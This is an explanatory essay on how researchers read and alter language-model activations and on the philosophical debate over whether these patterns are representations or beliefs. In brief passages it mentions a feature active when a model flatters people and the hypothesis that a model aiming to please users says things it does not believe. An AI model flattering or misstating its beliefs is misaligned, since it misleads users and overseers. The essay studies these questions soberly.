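# What internal representations in large language models are, and how they should be described

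## Activations, and how researchers read and change them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers find patterns in these numbers that correspond to languages, places, people and much else. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As the model processed a Spanish passage, they found a pattern for "Spanish" and replaced it with the pattern for "French". The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

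It is doubtful that the model now believed the passage was French, because a person who believed that would hardly have continued in Spanish. People disagree about how to describe such patterns, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some knowledge of how a model works and what researchers can do to it.

### From text to word scores

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in a table learned during training. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of models, credits an Anthropic post with introducing the idea. The post is about the mathematics of transformers, the design that nearly all current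 language models share.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering models from the inside, write the work of one layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling of the numbers, they come to this:

- stream after attention = stream + output of the attention block
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP block

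Attention moves information between positions. Take the text "The Space Needle is in the city of". At the last position, the stream starts with little more than the word "of", so any useful information about Seattle has to come from earlier positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Some of the head's parameters determine which positions it reads from, and others determine what information it moves. Researchers have found heads with fairly narrow functions, such as copying the correct name, like "Mary", to the position where the model has to produce it.

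The MLP block works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and each neuron has an input vector and an output vector. The model multiplies the stream by the input vector entry by entry, sums the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is how strongly the neuron fires, and the model adds the output vector to the stream in proportion to it. Some output vectors raise the scores of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media" in an example from Zhang and colleagues.

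After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the blocks only add to the stream, the stream's final value is the sum of the starting vector and what all the heads and neurons added. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a given part of the model contributed to a given token's score.

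### Activations as points in a space

At one layer and one token position, the stream usually holds several thousand numbers, according to *J-Space* (2026), a plain-language account of the Anthropic work. Researchers treat each activation as a point in space with these numbers as its coordinates, just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room. The same arithmetic gives distances and angles in thousands of dimensions, even though nobody can picture such a space, so researchers can ask which activations lie near each other and in which directions they differ.

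A direction in this space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change together, such as up two on one entry, up one on another, and down two on a third. Directions matter because a property such as "this text is in Spanish" may appear as a small coordinated shift across thousands of entries, none of which means much alone. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that models encode features, meaning single properties or concepts, as directions. That models in general do this remains a hypothesis, and several of the tools below work well only to the extent that it is true.

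### Reading an activation

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, to read the language of a text, they collect activations from Spanish and English texts, label each one "Spanish" or "English", and fit a set of weights. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and converts the total to a probability between zero and one. If the probe does well on texts that were not used in training, the activations contain information about the language in a form that a simple method can read. Researchers can repeat this for each layer to find where the information is easiest to read.

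Recovering information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare a probe to a device that decodes ripples on a pond. If someone threw in block letters that spell a word, a good enough device could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe can also learn the task from its labels instead of detecting something the model had already computed. Researchers therefore run controls, such as training the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can achieve by memorising.

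The difference of means needs no training. Researchers average the activations from texts with a property and subtract the average from texts without it. In the Anthropic paper, the team recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a given concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The method is sensitive to the choice of texts, because the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets. If all the Spanish passages come from newspapers and all the English ones from novels, the resulting direction will mix language and genre.

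Unlike both of these methods, the logit lens doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary. *J-Space* tries this on a small open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of the layers examined, the top words were fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true late in the model but much less so early on, where the output is often gibberish. Gibberish from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer holds nothing of interest. A sensible word in the ranking, like a successful probe, doesn't establish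 that the model uses that information.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find a model's features without naming them beforehand. The method is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. People or other models then work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. The resulting sums reconstruct the activations fairly well, but Zhang and colleagues warn that even small errors can build up and make the computation diverge from the original model's. A feature's presence in the list is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model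 itself uses that feature.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only three numbers. Two Spanish passages produce (5, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), and two English passages produce (2, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 2). The Spanish average is (3, 2, 1) and the English average is (1, 1, 3). Subtracting the English average from the Spanish average gives the concept direction, (2, 1, −2).

An activation's score against this direction comes from multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. For the first Spanish passage, the score is 5×2 + 1×1 + 2×(−2) = 7. The other Spanish passage scores 5 and the English ones score −4 and −2, so the score separates the two languages in these four activations, although no single entry does.

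Suppose a new activation is (2, 1, 3). Its score is 4 + 1 − 6 = −1. The Spanish average scores 6 and the English average scores −3, so the midpoint is 1.5 and the new activation is on the English side. Adding the direction to it gives (4, 2, 1), which scores 8 and is on the Spanish side.

| Activation | Numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish average | (3, 2, 1) | 6 |
| English average | (1, 1, 3) | −3 |
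| New activation | (2, 1, 3) | −1 |
| New activation plus half the direction | (3, 1.5, 2) | 3.5 |
| New activation plus the whole direction | (4, 2, 1) | 8 |

Adding the direction once raises the score by 9, which equals the gap between the two averages. This rise follows from the arithmetic and would happen with any direction. It is informative only if a real model produces different text when it continues from the altered activation.

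### Changing an activation

Researchers test what effect activations have through an intervention, which is a deliberate change to activations while the model is processing text. The reasoning, as Millière and Buckner explain it, is that one thing is a cause of another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second.

Steering, the operation in the worked example, means adding a multiple of a direction to the stream, or forcing a feature to a chosen strength, and then letting the model continue. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature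 can drive what the model writes, but ordinary text never activates a feature that strongly, so the result is weak evidence about what the feature does at normal strengths.

Steering can also fail when probes can read the relevant information from a model's activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained probes to detect a hazard from the activations. It also computed the difference between the mean activations for cases where the model had caught the hazard and cases where it had missed it, then added that direction during processing. The probes detected the hazard almost perfectly, but the interventions could not correct the model's errors.

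In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's computation and test what the model can no longer do. They may set a neuron or a head to zero, or remove an activation's component along a direction. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model switched its output to English when neurons that fire mainly for Chinese were set to zero. Zero is not always a neutral value. In the worked example, a score of zero lies on the English side of the halfway mark, and some researchers substitute an average value for this kind of reason. Ablating a neuron that serves several purposes will also impair unrelated abilities. If nothing changes after an ablation, the part may have been idle, or another part may have done its job instead.

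Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the standard example, researchers run the model on the Space Needle sentence and store its activations. They then run it again with random noise on the tokens for "Space Needle", which sharply lowers the probability of "Seattle", and restore the stored activations at one layer and position at a time. If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation carries information the answer depends on. Restoring early MLP blocks at the words "Space Needle" or late attention blocks at the final word brought the answer back, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact at the name and later moves it to the position where it predicts the next word. In another experiment in the survey, researchers patched a "male" pattern into a model's processing of a patient description. The text changed from "Ms." to "Mr.", and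 the model's answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no.

Patching gives about the strongest evidence available that part of a model causally affects a behaviour, but only for that behaviour and the pair of inputs tested. Testing another pair may identify different parts. Mixing two runs can also put the model in a state that neither text would have produced, which may account for some of the effect. The same swap can affect some behaviours and not others, as with the Spanish passage, where it redirected some of the model's answers but did not change its continuation.

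### The vocabulary of the dispute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) defines folk psychology as our everyday way of making sense of intentional actions in mental terms. For example, we explain that Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Belief and desire are the central examples of propositional attitudes, which are mental states that a subject directs at a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. If one person fears that it will rain and another hopes that it will, their attitudes share a proposition but have very different effects on what they do.

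In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies the notion of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, to AI. He distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a network would hold in its weights. On his scheme, a direction for "Spanish" corresponds at most to a concept. A belief would also require a proposition, such as "This passage is in Spanish", and an attitude to that proposition.

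A sub-personal state belongs to part of a system and explains how the system works, whereas folk psychology describes the whole person. For example, a person sees that a cup is within reach, while a process in their visual system estimates the distance by comparing the images from the two eyes. Some philosophers object to words like "estimates" here, arguing that what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts. Daniel Dennett, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, replied that parts of brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that this likeness justifies extending the words to them. The same question of whether psychological words can describe parts of a system comes up with every direction, neuron and attention head in a language model.

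People who accept much the same experimental results disagree about how to describe them. Chalmers and others want to describe models in terms of beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes, refining these concepts if the everyday versions prove too crude. Others borrow from cognitive science and neuroscience. The Anthropic team, for example, compares part of a model's activity to a "global workspace", a shared store in the brain from which many processes draw. A third group holds that models differ enough from minds and brains to need new words and a theory of their own. Sceptics deny that the patterns are representations at all. As Beckmann and Queloz describe the sceptics' objection, any system that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with what the text describes, but correlation does not make those variables about anything.

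## Whether activations contain representations at all

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that called for more research into interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a leading interpretability researcher, spoke at the launch. A month later, in *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) objected that researchers still disagree about what a model's "internal representations" are and how to find them. They think the search repeats an old mistake from psychology.

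### The charge of reification

The mistake is reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. In the early twentieth century, psychologists such as Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt summarised people's scores on many tests with factor analysis, a method that replaces a large set of correlated variables with a few combined ones. They took a single factor, known as g, to be general intelligence, and then used it to explain the scores they had computed it from. But the calculation produces a factor whatever the cause of the correlations. Children who do well in vocabulary may also do well in arithmetic because both depend on one ability, or because they went to better schools, and the factor would be the same either way.

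Weatherby and colleagues take this criticism from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, and add the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything". Factor analysis will return a factor even from unrelated data on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers, and someone can invent a meaning for it.

Weatherby and colleagues regard the sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis that needs more computation. It returns a list of features because it is trained to, and the labels that language models write for those features are sometimes poor. In one experiment they cite, the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" was labelled "numeric values and related words". They consider the Golden Gate Bridge feature a cherry-picked example, and say that for every clean match with a recognisable concept there are hundreds or thousands of senseless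 sequences.

The sceptics could make an even stronger case about language models. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing the sentence cannot add information about the property, and the assumption ensures that none is lost. A sufficiently good probe could therefore identify a word's part of speech from the activations, but it could also do so from the sentence alone.

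The comparison with g is imperfect because researchers can raise a feature in a model, hold everything else fixed and observe the effects. Spearman could not do this with a pupil's g to see which test scores went up. Weatherby and colleagues know about these interventions, but they describe the Golden Gate experiment as a "toehold" for controlling the model and deny that it is real interpretation. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether some kinds of control are good evidence of representation.

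### The ontological wall

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, focus more on the categories researchers bring to a model than on the statistics. They borrow the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's term "ontological wall" for the limits people face because they have already divided a situation into objects, properties and relations in their own way. The resulting mistake, which Smith calls an inscription error, is to impose one's categories on a system, read them back off it, and take this for a discovery.

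Their main example is Anthropic's study of how Claude completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The study's diagram shows the model getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But the method produced many small features, some of them split in ways that people could not interpret, and the researchers grouped them by hand into clusters such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Some of the "Texas" in the diagram may therefore come from the people who drew it rather than from the model. The method also gave interpretable diagrams for only about 35% of prompts.

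Pafla and colleagues also argue that the things we want to explain arise through interaction, and so are not already inside the model. A piece of wood with a metal head is a hammer because of what people can do with it. A queue exists only as long as people keep to their turns. They also describe a baseball fielder who catches a fly ball without calculating its path, by running so that the ball stays in a particular position in their field of view. On this account, the meaning of a model's answer is not in its activations.

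To illustrate what they would count as an explanation, they describe a clinic that uses points to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The clinic adds 1 point for an abnormal ECG, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a marker of heart damage) and 0.5 for age over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with 2 points or more see a cardiologist that day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal ECG has 1.5 points, which rises to 2.5 if the troponin result comes back high. The staff can see what changed the decision and what would reverse it. A chatbot in the same clinic gives plausible reasons, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

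This is a good argument that a list of features would be of little use to the clinic's staff, but a much weaker one that the model has no representations. A fact about the model's activations can be true even if a nurse can't act on it. The fielder example shows that skilled behaviour doesn't always require an internal model of the thing being tracked, which is a reason to test for one in each case.

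Researchers can also test for inscription errors. If "Texas" were just a label on an arbitrary group of features, replacing them with the features labelled "California" should not reliably change the answer to Sacramento. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view to Pafla and colleagues. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They require these explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so it must be possible for a proposed explanation to fail a test like this one.

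### What a representation would have to be

Before testing for representations, researchers need to know what counts as one. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends a distinction from philosophy between a representation's vehicle, the thing that represents, and its content, what is represented. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in a model and sometimes a property in the world, such as having fur. The distinction matters because a researcher may be right that a pattern does something in the model but wrong about what it represents.

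Philosophers have several accounts of what makes an internal state represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) review the main ones and argue that language models satisfy all of them.

- **Informational accounts** require the vehicle to carry information about the content, as smoke does about fire. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state makes it more probable. Probes bear on this condition, but it is easy to meet, as the sceptics point out.
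- **Causal accounts**, which Goldstein and Levinstein trace to Jerry Fodor, require the vehicle to help produce behaviour. For example, a probe on a model trained on Othello moves might recover the moves and work out the board from its own knowledge of the rules, while the model itself made no use of the board.
- **Structural accounts** require relations among the vehicles to mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on how models represent colours and directions.
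- **Teleosemantic accounts** require the vehicle to have come about through a process of selection, such as evolution, that favoured it for carrying the information. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as such a process. They acknowledge that training rewards plausible or pleasing text and puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, so it is open to argument what exactly it selects for.

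Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from this literature into conditions that researchers can test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state them as follows. A pattern represents a property, in the context of a task, if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property;
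2. the system uses that information to perform the task;
3. the pattern can misrepresent the property.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, and also objects to making representation relative to a task. But the third condition is useful against the sceptics because it excludes many mere correlations. Smoke correlates with fire, for example, but smoke without a fire is not an error, so smoke does not meet the condition.

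### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues apply the conditions to a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural method is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the two results.

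They also give a small network that does this. It takes four numbers, two for the shapes (1 for a diamond, 0 for a square) and two for the faces (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown). One hidden unit subtracts the second shape's number from the first's, and another subtracts the first's from the second's. Each outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both units therefore output 0 when the shapes match, and one of them outputs 1 when they differ. Another two units do the same for the faces. The rest of the network answers "no" if exactly one pair differs, and "yes" otherwise.

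The candidate vehicle is the pair of face units, and the candidate content is that the two faces have the same expression. The information condition holds because both units are at zero when, and only when, the faces match.

Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy the values of the face units from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). This is a form of patching in which the researchers already know what the answer should be if their account of the network is correct.

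| Run | Shapes | Faces | Shape units | Face units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | diamond, diamond | smile, smile | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| Source | square, diamond | smile, frown | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| Base with the source's face units | diamond, diamond | smile, smile | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no |

The network answers "yes" to each input on its own, so copying the source's answer could not have produced the "no". The network must have combined "the shapes match" from the base with "the faces differ" from the source, as the proposed method requires.

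The last run also shows how the pattern can misrepresent. Both faces in the input are smiling, but the face units are in the state that normally goes with different faces, so the network gives the wrong answer.

In this run, the researchers caused the error. A trained network could also make one without intervention, if a particular pair of different faces put its units in the state for "same" and it gave the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that one could describe this network as correctly running a slightly different method that counts the pair as the same, in which case it misrepresents nothing. To call the answer an error, one has to prefer the simple method that fits the network almost perfectly to the more complicated one that fits it exactly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple method may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as something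 to correct. These are good reasons, but they depend partly on what people want from an explanation, so the network's activations alone may not be enough to determine whether it has misrepresented anything.

### Control tasks for probes

Nobody can check a language model by hand like this, so researchers have to rely on trained tools, and a trained tool may itself compute the information that they attribute to the model. This problem first arose with probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task to measure it. Suppose a probe has to read each word's part of speech from a model's activations. For the control task, researchers assign every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "walked" always 4, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels played no part in the model's training, so a probe that predicts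 them well must have memorised which label goes with which word.

Suppose a large probe gets 97% of the parts of speech right and 92% of the arbitrary labels, while a simpler probe gets 95% and 70%. The large probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it does only 5 points better on them than on the arbitrary labels, compared with 25 points for the simpler probe. The simpler probe's result is better evidence that the activations hold parts of speech in an accessible form, because that probe is less able to learn the task by memorising.

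*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects this reasoning. It argues that researchers who want to measure how much information the activations contain should use the best probe they can train, and that there is no difference between a probe that extracts the information and one that learns the task. This seems right about the quantity of information. But the sceptics' complaint is that this quantity is guaranteed to be high, so what matters is whether the model itself can access the information and uses it.

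### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general version of the test with the shapes and faces. Researchers propose an algorithm and try to show that a network implements it. They go through the following steps:

1. They write down the algorithm with its intermediate variables, such as "the faces match".
2. They choose a map that translates the network's activations into values of those variables.
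3. They pick a base and a source input and work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if one of its variables took the value it has for the source.
4. They make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether it gives that answer.
5. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps for which the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

When an algorithm exactly matches a network, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. Geiger and colleagues write this as τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω turns it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. A probe only has to get the right values when the network runs normally,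 while this equation also has to hold for every intervention that ω covers.

In the small network, the map was simple because each comparison had its own two units. Trained networks rarely have such a simple map. Geiger and colleagues report finding no set of units that matched the algorithm's variables in a network that had learned the shapes-and-faces task by ordinary training. The match appeared after they rotated the space of activations. A rotation preserves the distances between points but makes each new coordinate a mixture of the old ones. In a method called distributed alignment search, researchers train the rotation until swaps along the new coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

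This answers much of the charge of reification, because a swap can easily produce the wrong answer, whereas factor analysis would have found a factor in the test scores whatever had caused them. The weakness is that the researchers train the map, so once again their tool, rather than the model, might be producing the result.

### When any network matches any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly limited kind of map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of finite texts is, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that the network can reach every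 possible answer from every layer.

Roughly, because each input produces its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table that assigns each activation the values the algorithm would have had for that input. When researchers swap one of these values, the map can send the new combination to an activation that happens to make the network produce the required answer. The map therefore always passes the test, even if nothing in it corresponds to how the network gets its answers.

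Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using a small three-layer network on a version of the shapes-and-faces task. With a powerful map, itself a ten-layer neural network, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. With rotations, the match became much worse in the third layer, which on its own might have suggested that the comparisons were no longer there in a usable form. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

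They did a similar experiment with Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the researchers could match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. An untrained model doesn't follow this algorithm in any interesting sense, so the map must have supplied most of the algorithm.

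Researchers may not be able to find every match in practice, despite the theorem. On the shapes-and-faces task, one proposed algorithm copied the first object into a variable. It stayed at around 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, and they think even their most powerful map was too small for it.

### Why the form of the encoding matters

Given this result, researchers who allow only simple maps may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form, but if they allow complicated maps, they can find almost any algorithm they like. They can't use interventions alone to decide which maps to allow, so they have to assume something about how models encode information. They usually assume that models encode features as directions (the linear representation hypothesis), which limits them to maps like rotations.

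A reasonable argument for this choice is that if a variable lies along a direction, a head or neuron in the next layer can read it with a single weighted sum. If reading it takes a ten-layer network, that network may be computing the variable instead of finding it. The Pythia results also support this choice. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while the rotations' accuracy rose roughly with the model's own performance.

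Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for the linear hypothesis, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may learn part of it. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks for which the hypothesis doesn't hold. Trained to repeat sequences of symbols, these networks store each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues knew of no one who had shown that a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts this way.

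Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the theorem. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that all these matches are good explanations. A good explanation helps people predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Unlike a lookup table, the explanation that a child solves the task by comparing shapes and faces predicts that the child should also manage with shapes and arrows, provided they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow.

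Sutter and colleagues' own data support this point. A map they trained on texts with one set of names did badly on texts with different names. Such tests reduce the need to decide in advance which maps are legitimate, but they don't remove it, because the complicated maps did generalise to new texts that used familiar names. How much a match proves therefore depends on how different the new inputs are from the training texts. Another sensible check is to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model, which serves the same purpose for causal abstraction as control tasks do for probes.

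### What survives of the sceptical case

Suppose a simple map finds a pattern in a trained model but not in an untrained one, and the pattern predicts the effects of swaps on new kinds of input. Meehl's point about correlation is then a weak objection, because the pattern could have failed any of these tests. Calling it a statistical artefact would be misleading. If it can also misrepresent the input, it meets all of Harding's conditions.

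However, few patterns have been tested in all these ways. A sparse autoencoder may return millions of features, and researchers usually know most of them only from the texts that activate them and a label written by a language model. The criticism in *Reify This* is fair for those features, and a striking result from intervening on one feature is not evidence that the others are representations.

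The sceptics' case is also stronger about content than about vehicles. An intervention can show that a pattern affects the output, but the label given to the pattern usually covers many more cases than anyone has tested. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a vision model that may represent dogs or just fluffy-looking things. If all the dogs in the test images are fluffy, swapping the pattern will have the same effects whichever description is correct. Similarly, if the child in Geiger and colleagues' example fails with arrows, the state that seemed to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness of faces. Researchers can narrow down the content by testing cases where the candidate descriptions imply different results, but they first have to think of the alternatives.

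For the same reason, part of the ontological wall remains. In causal abstraction, researchers write the algorithm, so they can only confirm or reject variables they have thought of. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that several different algorithms can match the same network, so success with one set of categories doesn't rule out another. Pafla and colleagues go too far if they conclude from this that the categories come only from the observer, because the network's behavior can contradict predictions based on those categories. But a model may well sort its inputs into categories nobody has a word for, and we would learn very little about those from tests built around "Texas" or "the faces match".

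## The case for describing models in terms of beliefs and desires

A pattern can meet all of Harding's conditions and still be far from a belief. A thermostat has a state that carries information about the temperature, controls the heating and is sometimes wrong, but few people would say it believes the room is cold. Some philosophers nevertheless think "belief", "desire" and "intention" are the right words for what goes on in language models, or close enough to be useful. Some of them look inside the model for states that function as beliefs. Others think it is enough for the model to behave as something with beliefs would.

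The choice of words has practical consequences. As Chalmers points out, an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. A list of the topics each system is processing might be the same.

### From representations to beliefs

The argument that Goldstein and Levinstein examine has, in effect, three premises:

1. Having beliefs and desires is a matter of having internal representations and dispositions to act on them.
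2. Language models have internal representations of the world.
3. Language models have robust dispositions to act.

They accept the first because nearly every theory of belief and desire combines representations with dispositions to act. They argue that models have representations but consider it an open question whether models have dispositions to act, so they don't conclude that models have beliefs.

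Their case for representations rests largely on the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic accounts. They add a condition from Fodor, that the representations must affect behaviour roughly as folk psychology says beliefs do. Part of their evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Musker and Pavlick, who gave GPT-4 short stories about objects such as a bundle of thick cloth on a stick. The stories varied why someone had made the object, how it was structured, and what a later user wanted and did with it. Like people, GPT-4 was less likely to call the object a mop if any of these didn't fit a mop, and the object's structure and use mattered more than its history. But Musker and Pavlick looked only at the model's answers, and they didn't conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models of objects.

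One piece of contrary evidence is that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail when asked about B, which would be odd in a person who believed the statement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that there may be no fact about how closely a system has to match folk psychology. A robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions slightly, and they think language models meet them much better.

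Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its complex behaviour, so they give most weight to how it is disposed to act. On this view, a system wants an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. It believes a claim if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the claim were true. A system could therefore represent a great deal and still have no beliefs, because its behaviour is too disorganised to be explained in this way.

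Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that many models act only by producing text, since a person confined to text could still have beliefs. They also point to coding agents, which are models that can use tools such as editors and file systems. These agents divide a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plan when a step fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's request and believes that a certain file contains the bug.

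They see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and their behaviour reflects several kinds of training and instruction with no clear order of priority. The first two seem fairly weak, because employees also take goals from other people and someone with amnesia can still have beliefs. The third is more serious, because it suggests that an agent may have no single set of desires.

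Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the greatest threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This may be right, but then an attribution predicts nothing beyond that conversation. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This reply could be used to defend almost any attribution, so it needs independent evidence of what the model believes when it says something else. Such evidence would probably have to come from inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists, who identify beliefs with internal states that play the right role, because researchers can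 inspect everything a model computes.

### Logging a model's attitudes

Chalmers wants to use this access to build what he calls a thought logger, which would take the computational facts about a model, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. The idea comes from a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974: given all the physical facts about a man named Karl, work out what he believes, desires and means. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a model.

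Chalmers gives an example log for a chess-playing system. The system has the goal of winning. It judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms behind them.

A list of active concepts is much less informative than a description of beliefs and desires. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition would not show whether the model believed it, wanted it or supposed it for the sake of argument. Some features may not be concepts. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

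None of the existing methods produces such a log:

- **Sparse autoencoders** mostly yield concepts.
- **Propositional probes**, which Feng and colleagues developed in 2024, can recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Researchers have to choose the kinds of statement in advance, and the probes don't distinguish between attitudes.
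- **Editing a stored fact** can have some of the effects of changing a belief. After researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead it to name the Eiffel Tower.
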